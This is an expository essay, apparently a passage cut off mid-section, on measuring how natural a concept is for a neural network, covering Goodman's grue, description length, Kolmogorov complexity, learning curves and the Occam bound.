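# Measuring how natural a concept is for a learned model

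## What it means for a concept to be natural for a model

In machine learning and the psychology of categories, a concept is a rule that sorts inputs into those that fall under it and those that do not. Experiments represent the rule as a labelling, which is a list of inputs each marked yes or no. Researchers often describe some concepts as natural for a neural network and others as unnatural, and they report that networks learn the natural ones faster, represent them more cleanly or generalize them better. Such a finding is a naturalness effect. How informative it is depends on what researchers mean by "natural", and they have meant several things.

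Eight objects are enough to show the difficulty. Each is large or small, red or blue, and a circle or a square, with one object for every combination. A concept assigns yes or no to each object, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts, most of which no language has a word for. Two that don't depend on shape are "red" and "red if and only if large". The second covers the large red objects and the small blue ones.

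| Objects (circle and square alike) | "red" | "red if and only if large" |
|---|---|---|
| large red | yes | yes |
| large blue | no | no |
| small red | yes | no |
| small blue | no | yes |

Both concepts have four members, so the number of yes labels doesn't favor either one. Most people would still call the first natural and the second contrived, but it is surprisingly hard to say why.

How natural a concept is also depends on whether the network has been pretrained. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs match the labels. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights. If it learns "red" more quickly, the cause must lie in its architecture, the way the objects are encoded as numbers, the training procedure or the examples. A pretrained network has already been trained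 on other data, often a vast collection of text or images, and its weights still reflect that data when training on the new concept begins. It might learn "red" quickly only because the earlier data contained many red things and many uses of the word "red".

### Rival generalizations from the same data

Suppose a learner sees labels for only the four large objects, yes for the red ones and no for the blue ones. "Red" fits these labels, but so does "red if and only if large", and the two concepts disagree about every small object. In total, 16 of the 256 concepts fit, one for each way of labelling the small objects. Averaged over those 16, any guess about a small object is right half the time, which is a small example of the no-free-lunch results in learning theory. The learner's choice among these concepts therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalization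 over another when the data fit both. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes inductive bias as abstract knowledge that narrows the learner's search for a solution, and notes that statisticians call it a prior.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so these observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims make conflicting predictions about the first emerald that someone digs up after *t*. Goodman was arguing against David Hume's view that valid predictions are the ones that conform to past regularities. "Regularities are where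 you find them, and you can find them anywhere," he wrote. As an example of a regularity that would not continue, he noted that everything his listeners had heard so far came before the final sentence of his lecture.

Goodman argued that whether a concept seems artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts from. "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition has two clauses and mentions a date. But suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", and would find green the contrived concept. The same is true of the eight objects. If a language had the single word "rarge" for "red if and only if large" and no word for "red", its speakers would have to define red as "rarge if and only if large". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New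 Riddle of induction* (2025) makes the point that a reply that deals only with grue has not solved the riddle, and this example supports it because no date is involved.

Goodman's own solution was to favor "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it, and not "grue", to make predictions. Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), calls this somewhat pessimistic, because this record of use may be a historical accident. He sees the same riddle in deep learning. Some of the features that leave networks open to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) make no sense to people, yet networks learn them. Scott Aaronson is less troubled. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) he remarks that people who define their basic concepts against the structure of the world should expect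 clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. That seems right, but it assumes that the world has such a structure, and a learner that has seen only the large objects can't detect it.

A network's input encoding serves as its starting vocabulary. If three numbers encode an object's size, colour and shape, the network can read "red" from one of them but has to combine two to get "rarge". If a number for rarge replaces the colour number, the network can read "rarge" directly and has to combine two numbers to get "red", although the objects have not changed. In a pretrained network, the internal activations produced by earlier training serve as the starting vocabulary for any concept learned on top of them.

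### Where naturalness might come from

David Lewis held that the world determines which properties are natural. His *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) counts any class of things as a property, however arbitrary the class, so any two things share infinitely many properties, and sharing one does not make them alike. He therefore singled out a small minority as natural. Sharing these properties makes things resemble each other, and they matter to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees: Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast "negatively charged" with "either negatively charged or part of a spoon". Lewis hinted at a way to measure the degrees, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* spells out. On this measure, one property is more natural than another if it has a simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones.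 The entry calls it an entirely open question whether this works. If it does, it blocks the trick with "rarge", because the speaker no longer chooses the vocabulary. But an experimenter cannot measure naturalness by counting the symbols in these definitions, because nobody has the full list of perfectly natural properties. Lewis himself doubted that colours would be on it, and he expected the chain of definitions from physics up to cats and pencils to be long.

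The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors represents things as points in a conceptual space, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness and whose distances stand for how dissimilar things seem to people. He proposed that a natural property is a convex region of such a space, meaning that it contains every point lying between any two of its members. Green is convex, but in a space with dimensions for colour and time, grue is not, because it switches from green to blue at *t*. "Red if and only if large", or rarge, is not convex either. Large red circles and small blue ones are members, but a large blue circle is not, even though it lies between them, differing from each in a single attribute. These results depend on the choice of dimensions, and if rarge replaces colour as a dimension, "red" is no longer convex. Gärdenfors raised this worry himself and answered that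 interaction with reality, through evolution and during a person's own life, shapes the space. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, find this answer too weak, arguing that convexity picks out the concepts that suit a mind but does not distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. Their objection is serious in metaphysics but matters less when asking what is natural for a particular network, where dependence on the learner is part of the question, and researchers have gone on to test for convexity in networks' activations.

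The natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, makes three claims. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. For example, predicting how a gas will affect its surroundings requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of each molecule. The second claim is that a wide variety of learners converge on the same summaries, and the third is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. Each claim could fail while the others hold. Networks might converge on summaries that people have never had a use for. They also seem more likely to learn the human concept of "tree" than that of "justice", which may owe a good deal to human evolutionary history.

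Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that bears on convergence. It concerns two ideal probabilistic reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them through different hidden variables. Each reasoner's variable must account for everything that links the two parts, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when X₁ alone determines her variable and X₂ alone also determines it. This condition is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, and Alice's would then have to be a function of it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets the condition, because any chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant chunks are independent given the temperature.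 One advantage of the criterion is that one can compute it from the distribution of the data, without reference to how fast anything learns. But many distributions contain no such variable, and the theorem does not show that a network in training will find one that exists.

Researchers disagree about whether real networks converge. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores against a baseline from randomly permuted data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in similarity with scale then largely vanished for global measures but remained for a local one, agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours.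 In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues answer that the correction can itself remove the global trend when researchers apply it to a maximum over layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights score 0.864 on centered kernel alignment, a global similarity measure, while trained ones score 0.612. Some of the similarity between networks therefore exists before training, and the paper attributes the rest to shared architecture and shared data. All these scores compare whole representations, and none of them measures whether two networks draw the boundary of a given concept in the same place, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

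### Five measures and three explanations

Researchers who want a number for the naturalness of a single concept have five main options.

- Description length is the number of symbols or bits in the shortest description of the concept in a stated language.
- Ease of learning is how quickly a learner masters the concept, in examples, training steps or the area under its learning curve.
- Linear decodability is how accurately a linear probe, a small classifier that works from a weighted sum of a pretrained model's activations, predicts the concept on examples outside its training set.
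- MDL probing (for minimum description length) counts the bits it takes to transmit the concept's labels to someone who already has the model's activations.
- Human agreement is how far the concept matches the categories people use, judging by their labels, words, similarity judgments or learning.

Three properties of a concept can produce a naturalness effect. The first is simplicity, which means the concept has a short description in terms of the inputs or features the learner works with. The second is frequency in the training data, whether of the concept's instances, its name or the task of applying it. The third is human agreement, which is also used as a measure of naturalness. It can produce the effect because people choose, describe and label the data and decide how to encode them.

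"Red" has a shorter description in the usual attributes than "red if and only if large", appears far more often in captions and prose, and has its own English word. If a pretrained network learns "red" faster, any of these differences could explain it. Training a network from scratch on the eight objects, each shown equally often, rules out most of the rival explanations, but a person still chose to represent colour with its own number.

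### Why the measure must be independent of the effect

If "natural" is defined as "easily learned by this network", then the claim that the network learns natural concepts easily is empty, because no result could contradict it. If the network had learned "rarge" in ten steps and "red" in ten thousand, "rarge" would have counted as the natural concept and the claim would still hold.

Lewis rejected a similar move in metaphysics, which he called a psychologistic theory of naturalness. On that theory, properties are natural because they happen to figure in human thoughts. Lewis held that nobody can work out what a thought is about without already treating some properties as better candidates than others, so the distinction has to come first. The parallel with networks is loose, since one can count training steps without deciding what a network's states are about. But both accounts make the same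 mistake of explaining a preference by a property that consists in having that preference.

Ease of learning can still be used as a measure. The number of training steps one network needs to learn a concept may predict how well a different network generalizes it, and that prediction could turn out false. Linear decodability needs more care, because training a linear probe is already a way of learning the concept from pretrained features. If we use it to predict how fast another simple classifier learns from those same features, the measure and the effect are nearly the same experiment.

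Circularity is harder to notice when it enters through the choice of language, space or layer. Description length depends on a language, convexity on a space, and a probe on a layer of a particular model. A researcher who tries different languages until the description lengths match the learning speeds has built the effect into the measure, and as "rarge" shows, a language can be found to fit almost any result. The researcher can avoid this by fixing the language, space or layer before training starts, or by choosing it on one set of concepts and testing it on another.

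## The length of a concept's shortest description

A language of thought is a formal language for writing concepts down. It has words for basic properties, such as "red" and "large", operators such as "and" and "not", and rules for combining them. Jerry Fodor popularized the hypothesis that people think in such a language, but researchers can use one to measure concepts without accepting that hypothesis. Every concept has infinitely many formulas, since "red" is also "not not red", so researchers define a concept's description length as the number of symbols in the shortest formula that is true of its members and of nothing else.

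### "Red" and "red if and only if large"

Suppose we count every property word and every operator, and ignore brackets. "Red" has length 1 in any language with a word for red. In a language with an "if and only if" operator, "red if and only if large" has length 3. If the only operators are "and", "or" and "not", the shortest formula is "(red and large) or not (red or large)", which has length 8. The part before the first "or" covers the large red objects, and the part after it covers the small blue ones. Removing "if and only if" widens the difference in length between the two concepts from 2 symbols to 7.

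*Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) lists the shortest formulas in three other languages for every concept on two properties. The table below combines these languages with the two just described. "Xor" means exactly one of the two properties, "nor" means neither, and "nand" means not both.

| Operators | Shortest formula for "red if and only if large" | Length |
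|---|---|---|
| iff, and, or, not | red iff large | 3 |
| xor, or, not | not (red xor large) | 4 |
| nor, and, or, not | (red and large) or (red nor large) | 7 |
| and, or, not | (red and large) or not (red or large) | 8 |
| nand | (red nand large) nand ((red nand red) nand (large nand large)) | 11 |

No choice of operators can make "red if and only if large" shorter than "red", because a single word is already the shortest possible formula. Reversing their order would require different basic properties, such as "rarge" in place of "red". For other pairs of concepts, the choice of operators can change which one is shorter. With "nor", "and", "or" and "not", "red and large" has length 3 and "red if and only if large" has length 7. With "xor", "or" and "not", "red and large" becomes "not (not red or not large)", which has length 6, and "red if and only if large" has length 4.

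Counting symbols favours languages with many operators, because it carries no penalty for adding one. Counting bits corrects for this, because each symbol takes log₂ *k* bits in a language with *k* different symbols. With three property words (one each for colour, size and shape), the language in the top row has seven symbols at about 2.8 bits each, so "red if and only if large" takes 8.4 bits. The nand language has four symbols at 2 bits each, and the same concept takes 22 bits. The concept is 5.6 bits longer than "red" in the first language and 20 bits longer in the second, which is still a large difference.

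Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general condition on such a code in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. If ℓ(*f*) is the length of rule *f* in bits, the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*f*)) over all rules must not exceed 1. At most 2^*k* rules can therefore have a description of *k* bits or fewer. A researcher can invent a language that gives any chosen concept a short description, but only by making the descriptions of other concepts longer.

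### Short concepts and human learners

The standard human experiment comes from *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961). People sorted eight objects like those above, with three two-valued features, into two groups of four. There are 70 concepts with four members, but they fall into six types if it doesn't matter which feature plays which role. "Red" belongs to type I and "red if and only if large" to type II. People found type I easiest and type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder and roughly equal, and type VI, where membership depends on whether an object has an odd or even number of certain feature values, was the hardest.

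Jacob Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, argued that description length explains this order. He wrote concepts with "and", "or" and "not" but counted only mentions of properties, not the operators, as *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* notes. By his count, the six types have lengths 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. He also ran a new experiment on a wider range of concepts, and longer ones were again harder to learn. Szymanik, in *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, says that length explains 50% of the variance in Feldman's data, which is a strong result for a single number.

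Feldman's match with the six types is also less exact than it looked. Carcassi and Szymanik mention that Ronaldo Vigo pointed out that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest. For example, one type III concept can be written as "(red and large) or (not red and circle)", which mentions a property four times, not six. That is the same length as type II, yet people found type III harder.

Later models therefore no longer assumed that a learner holds one shortest formula. Noah Goodman (the cognitive scientist, not the author of the grue riddle), Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) gave an ideal Bayesian learner a language of logical rules. The learner considers many rules at once and weighs each by how well it fits the examples. Its predictions agreed well with people's judgments in several well-known experiments, both on average and for individual participants. They also agreed well for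 concepts defined over seven features.

Type V concepts follow a one-feature rule with exceptions, so they can show whether learners try the short rule first. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to classify eight cartoon bugs, six of which followed a one-feature rule and two of which broke it. Among people who saw the bugs in random order, 47.6% were using the rule alone by the third of five blocks of trials, and 25.4% were using the rule with its exceptions. Accuracy on the exceptions in the first block was 44%, below chance, as expected if people were applying the rule to them.

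For each participant, Rubruck and colleagues also trained one small network on the same sequence of 240 trials. After random-order training, 39.7% of these networks followed the rule alone and 41.3% followed the rule with its exceptions, compared with 30.2% and 44.4% of people. The similarity is partly due to fitting, since the researchers chose the learning rate and noise level that best reproduced human accuracy. The short rule also gives the right answer for three quarters of the bugs, so both people and networks could appear to prefer short rules when they had only learned the strongest correlation in the data.

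### Networks trained from scratch

Carcassi and Szymanik ran a much broader test. Four two-valued properties give 16 possible objects and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. They trained 25 networks on each concept, more than 1.6 million in total. Each network had four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units, and one output for its confidence that the object belonged to the concept. They measured learning effort as the average loss (the size of the network's errors) over 400 passes through the data, so a network that learned quickly scored low.

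For the other side of the comparison, they computed each concept's shortest formula in many languages. Nine operators can appear in a shortest formula, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of operators. They removed sets that cannot express every concept and sets that assign the same lengths as another set, which left 358 languages, all with the same four basic properties.

Length and learning effort rose together in all 358 languages. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. Every comparison used the same network results. Most of the variation came from two operators, "xor" and "if and only if". The correlation was much lower in languages that contained either one.

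Operators such as "if and only if" give short formulas to concepts that are hard for networks to learn. A network can't compute "red if and only if large" just by adding up evidence from colour and size, because being red counts towards membership for large objects and against it for small ones. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the perceptron, an early network without hidden layers, cannot learn concepts of this kind. Networks with hidden layers can, but they take longer than for concepts like "red". In a language with "if and only if", the description of "red if and only if large" is almost as short as that of "red", so the measure doesn't reflect this difficulty.

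This is some of the cleanest evidence that simplicity alone can produce a naturalness effect, because the networks had no earlier training and the study covered every possible concept, not only those with names. But the concepts also differ in size, from no members to 16, and a network can get a low loss on a concept with one member by nearly always answering no. Carcassi and Szymanik cite earlier work in which randomly initialized networks favored concepts with very few or very many members. Some of their correlation may therefore reflect concept size, and comparing only concepts of the same size would show how much.

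### Language models and rules in the prompt

A large language model can learn a concept from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested this in several language models with numerical concepts, written as formulas in a small language with logical and arithmetical operators. The models learned concepts with shorter formulas more easily. This result alone doesn't establish whether length was the cause, because the models were trained on a great deal of text, and people may write more often about the numerical concepts that have short formulas.

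*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two rules the language model GPT-4 follows when both fit every example in its prompt. Each example was a string of five to seven bits with a label. Under the simple rule, the label was the first bit, and under the complex rule it was the majority value of three bits, such as the second, fourth and fifth. Written with "and", "or" and "not", the majority rule takes 9 symbols and the first-bit rule takes 1. GPT-4 then had to label a new string on which the rules disagreed. Across 50 prompts, its answers matched the simple rule.

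To check that GPT-4 could also learn the majority rule, Deora and colleagues made prompts that the first-bit rule did not fit, and GPT-4's answers agreed more with the majority rule. But this check is weaker than it seems, because the prompts contained only strings on which the two rules disagreed. Since there were only two possible labels, every label was the opposite of its string's first bit, and so was the correct answer for the new string. GPT-4 could have succeeded by flipping the first bit, a rule with two symbols, without computing a majority.

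The main result also has a simpler possible explanation. The first bit's position makes it conspicuous, and copying it is an easy pattern to continue. Putting the simple rule on the fourth bit, or comparing several pairs of rules with different lengths, would separate the effect of length from that of position.

The same paper reports experiments on small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that show how a preference for simplicity can come from training. Deora and colleagues trained the transformers to predict the next symbol in random sequences. In half of the sequences, the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the previous symbol, and in the other half they depended on the previous three. Given a new sequence of the simpler kind, the transformers made predictions from the previous symbol alone, although a rule based on the previous three could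 also describe the sequence perfectly well if two of the three made no difference.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would do the same, even if it considered both kinds of sequence equally likely beforehand. For a sequence *X* of *T* symbols from an alphabet of size *V*, the log probability of *X*, if each symbol depends on the previous *s*, is roughly

log p(X | s) ≈ (fit to X) − ½ V^s (V − 1) log T.

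On a simple sequence, *s* = 1 and *s* = 3 fit about equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. With three symbols in the alphabet, the penalty is 3 log *T* for *s* = 1 and 27 log *T* for *s* = 3. The more flexible hypothesis, *s* = 3, scores worse because it spreads its probability over many more possible sequences.

When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on the complex sequences, the preference disappeared. These transformers used the previous three symbols even on sequences where one was enough. So at least in this setting, transformers needed simple sequences in their training data to acquire a preference for simplicity, because the architecture alone did not produce one. A pretrained language model may likewise favor short rules because they were common in its training data, in which case simplicity and frequency are not fully separate explanations.

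### The choice of basic operations

The main objection to description length is that it depends on the operators, and nobody knows which ones to use. The table above shows this for one concept. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) gives the range for all 65,536 concepts definable from four properties. With all nine operators, no concept needs a formula longer than 8 symbols. With nand alone, some need 16, and with only "or" and "not", some need 35.

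Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe these lengths as counts of symbols in one place and of operators in another, and Carcassi and Szymanik give 26, not 16, as the maximum for nand. A formula built from nand alone has one more property word than it has operators, so its total number of symbols is odd, and neither 16 nor 26 can be that total. Whichever figure is right, a concept that is short in one language can still be long in another. Studies that report description lengths should say what they count.

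One could choose the operators empirically, by finding the language whose description lengths best predict how hard concepts are for a learner. For the networks above, this would be one of the languages with a correlation near 0.77. But that correlation could not then be used as evidence that networks are biased toward simple concepts, because of the circularity described in the previous section.

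Even without circularity, it may be hard to identify the right language. Carcassi and Szymanik (2023), in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, simulated people who each used one of the 358 languages and preferred concepts with short formulas. A simulated experimenter then tried to work out the language from their answers alone. The paper concludes that an experimenter can in principle accurately recover the vast majority of the languages, although this depends crucially on the design of the experiment. But Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe the same work as succeeding in well under one percent of the simulated experiments.

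Both descriptions may be accurate, since one counts languages and the other counts experiments. Szymanik describes 25,776 experiments in which simulated participants saw between 1 and 15 members of a concept and then judged the remaining objects. Many of these experiments had few participants, or participants with only a weak preference for short formulas, so the experimenter could learn little about the language from their answers. In another 1,432 experiments, participants judged all 16 objects and received feedback after each one. The experimenter recovered most of the languages in these experiments if the preference for short formulas was strong. Languages with fewer operators were easier to recover, but choosing the most informative object to show next did not help.

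Real learners are harder cases than the simulated people, who used one of the 358 languages, all known to the experimenter. A neural network may not use any such language, in which case the best-fitting one only summarizes its behavior.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity is meant to remove the dependence on operators by using a general-purpose programming language, in which one can define any operator. The complexity K(*x*) of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. We can write a concept as a string by putting the objects in a fixed order and writing 1 for each object the concept includes and 0 for each one it excludes. If we list the eight objects as large red, large blue, small red and small blue, with the circle before the square each time, "red" is 11001100 and "red if and only if large" is 11000011.

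The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of programming language matters. For any two universal languages U and V (languages that can express every computation), there is a constant *c* such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program turns it into a U program that prints the same string, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string. An interpreter for U written in V does the same for U programs, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

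For long strings the constant hardly matters. If K(*x*) is a billion bits, an interpreter of ten thousand bits changes it by at most a thousandth of a percent. But for short strings the constant can be larger than the complexities themselves. Suppose concept A has complexity 40 in U, concept B has complexity 60, and *c* is 1,000. The theorem allows A to have complexity 300 in V and B to have complexity 200, which reverses their order. It guarantees the order only when the two complexities differ by more than 2*c*, here 2,000 bits.

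The concepts in these experiments cannot differ in complexity by that much. A program can always print the 16 labels of a four-property concept directly, so no such concept has a complexity much above 16 bits plus a fixed overhead for the print instruction. The interpreters usually take thousands of bits. The theorem therefore gives no information about which of the 65,536 concepts are simpler than others.

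Carcassi and Szymanik suggest that the theorem also applies to their Boolean languages, so that differences between them would become unimportant for sufficiently complex concepts. This seems to be a mistake, because the theorem concerns universal languages, and a Boolean formula cannot define a missing operator once and then reuse it. One example is the concept of having an odd number of *n* given properties. A formula using "xor" needs to mention each property only once, but V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that a formula using "and", "or" and "not" needs at least *n*² mentions. That is 4 mentions against 16 for four properties, and 10 against at least 100 for ten. The difference keeps growing with *n*, so no constant can bound it.

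Kolmogorov complexity also has a practical problem: no program can compute it for every string. Some researchers estimate it with compression algorithms. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* instead describes a language that can express any sequence using loops and similar routines but is too weak to be universal, so the shortest description can be computed. The result again depends on the choice of basic operations. The compression estimates also depend on how one encodes objects as bits, which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik regard as another form of the same arbitrary choice.

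### What a short description guarantees

There is one purpose for which the choice of language matters less. Yang and colleagues give a standard bound for a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits its examples. If the true rule has a description of *L* bits and the learner sees *n* random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

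(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 20-bit rule and 1,000 examples, this gives an error of at most 1.7% with 95% confidence. If another language doubles the rule's length, the bound rises only to 3.1%. The bound holds for any language the researcher fixes before seeing the data.

Networks also have description lengths, which Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, define by how far the weights can be compressed. They prove that if a short program produced the labels, the shortest network that fits them will probably label new examples correctly. For instance, if the task is to say whether a number between 1 and *N* is prime, the shortest network's error after *n* examples is at most of order (ln *N*)/*n*. But ordinary training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, may not find the shortest network.

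Both results cover only new examples that come from the same source as the old ones. Yang and colleagues point out that two languages can give similar bounds and still lead the learner to different rules that disagree on other inputs. For the learner in the previous section who saw only large objects, the shortest rule that fits is "red" in a language with a word for red and "rarge" in a language with that word instead. The bound holds in both cases.

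## How many examples or training steps a concept takes to learn

A more direct measure of how natural a concept is for a network is how long the network takes to learn it. A learning curve shows this by plotting accuracy against the number of labelled examples or training steps. Researchers reduce the curve to a single number in several ways. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a chosen error on new inputs. Steps to a fixed accuracy is the number of weight updates before the network first reaches that accuracy. The area under the curve, divided by the number of examples or steps it covers, is the average accuracy over training. Carcassi and Szymanik's average loss over 400 passes was a measure of this last kind.

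### Learning curves that cross

Suppose a network learns two concepts, A and B, with the following accuracies on new inputs.

| Labelled examples | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 85% | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| B | 50% | 55% | 70% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Which of two concepts is easier to learn can depend on the accuracy threshold or the stopping point. Suppose concept A mostly follows a one-feature rule but has exceptions, while concept B depends on a combination of features that the network takes a while to find. A reaches 80% accuracy after 100 examples and B after about 240, but B reaches 90% after about 280 examples and A after 367. Average accuracy over the first 500 examples is higher for A (83.0% to 78.5%), but over the first 1,000 it is higher for B (88.8% to 87.5%). A researcher should therefore either choose the threshold or stopping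 point before training or show the whole learning curve.

Counting examples can also give a different result from counting training steps, because a network usually sees each example many times. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With *n* images, a network needed about *a* + *b*/*n* passes through the data to get 95% of the training labels right. The constant *a* was 10.3 with the true labels and 34.7 with random labels, while *b* was about 75,000 for both.

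For all 50,000 images, the formula gives about 12 passes with the true labels and 36 with the random ones, so the random labelling is only three times as hard when measured in training steps. But its sample complexity is infinite, since no number of examples lets a network predict the random label of an unseen image, and accuracy on new images stayed near chance. Studies that count steps should report whether they measure accuracy on the training examples or on new ones. They should also compare training sets of the same size. With a sixteenth of the images, the true labels take about 34 passes, but each pass is shorter and the network takes fewer steps in total than with the full set.

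Accuracies are hard to compare when concepts have different numbers of possible answers. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that a network trained with 700 labelled images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, reached 88% accuracy on size, 71% on shape and 22% on colour. CLEVR has two sizes, three shapes and eight colours, so guessing would score 50%, 33% and 13%. The order stays the same after adjusting for guessing, with the network achieving 76% of the possible improvement over guessing for size, 57% for shape and 11% for colour. Colour accuracy was 89% with 52,500 labelled images, 75 times as many. The paper attributes the difficulty of colour to the varied appearance of colours. But a network could read colour almost directly from pixel values, so the difficulty may be specific to this model.

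### Deriving the Occam bound

The bound at the end of the previous section connects description length with sample complexity. Its derivation starts with a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Such a rule labels *m* random examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most 2^*L* rules of *L* bits, so the probability that some rule this inaccurate fits every example is at most 2^*L* · e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound, (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m*, which holds for every *L*-bit rule that fits the examples. If rules differ in length, the same argument works when we allow each rule *f* a failure probability of δ · 2^(−ℓ(*f*)). Yang and colleagues' condition on code lengths ensures that these probabilities add up to at most δ.

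For an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a 20-bit rule needs at most 169 examples and a 40-bit rule at most 308, or about seven more examples for each extra bit. These bounds apply to a learner that uses this code and picks the shortest rule that fits, and the number actually needed can be much lower. For example, adding an exception for one object in a million to a 20-bit rule takes about 20 more bits to name the object, which makes a 40-bit rule. But a learner with a few hundred examples will almost never see the exception, so it will pick the 20-bit rule, which is wrong about only one object in a million. In practice, 169 examples are enough for both concepts.

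The bound also depends on how concisely the program expresses the rule. In Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem about networks and short programs, the sufficient number of examples grows with the cube of the number of statements. The cube comes from how they convert programs into network weights. Doubling the statements while keeping the same variables multiplies the main term by eight, but that doesn't mean the concept takes eight times as many examples to learn.

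In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks easily fit random labels. Any code that covers every labelling of *m* examples needs about *m* bits for most labellings. With a code length of *L* = *m*, the bound on error is at least ln 2, or 0.69, which is worse than guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the class of rules available to these networks is not simple, even if we count only the rules that training can reach, yet the networks generalize well on natural data. The bound could still explain this generalization if training finds short rules whenever they exist, but that is a further assumption.

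### No learner finds every concept easy

David Wolpert proved in his no-free-lunch theorem (1996) that, averaged over all possible concepts, every learner performs at chance on inputs it has not seen. The first section gave a small example, the learner that saw only large objects. If a learner does better than chance on "red", it must do worse than chance on some other concept. How easy a concept is to learn therefore always depends on the learner.

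The theorem has limited practical relevance, because almost all the concepts it averages over look like random noise. A learner could do well on every concept anyone cares about if it did correspondingly worse on the noise. Whether general-purpose learners find concepts difficult in the same order is therefore an empirical question, and experiments on quantifiers and colour words provide some evidence.

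Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, looked for trade-offs on real data. They trained more than 6,000 small language models with different activation functions, the simple curves that transform signals inside a network. They tuned these curves on one dataset, froze them and used them to train new models from scratch, sometimes on a different dataset. Only 128 numbers carried over to the new models.

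Tuning improved learning on all seven datasets when both stages used the same dataset. Curves tuned on web text also helped with children's stories. Curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than standard ones on natural language and code, but curves tuned on natural language were about as good as standard ones for mathematics. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and the study compared whole bodies of text, so it did not measure how much changing the curves affects individual concepts.

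### An exact version for kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts a new input's label from the training labels, using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs called a kernel. Training an infinitely wide neural network from suitable starting weights is equivalent to kernel regression with a kernel that the architecture determines. For kernel regression, *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) replaces Wolpert's average over all concepts with a sum over a much smaller set.

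If we ignore shape, there are four objects. We write +1 for yes and −1 for no, so every labelling is a weighted sum of four patterns, which are "always yes", "red", "large" and "red if and only if large". These patterns are orthogonal, meaning that any two agree on half the objects. If the kernel depends only on how many properties two objects share, the patterns are its eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how much weight the kernel gives it.

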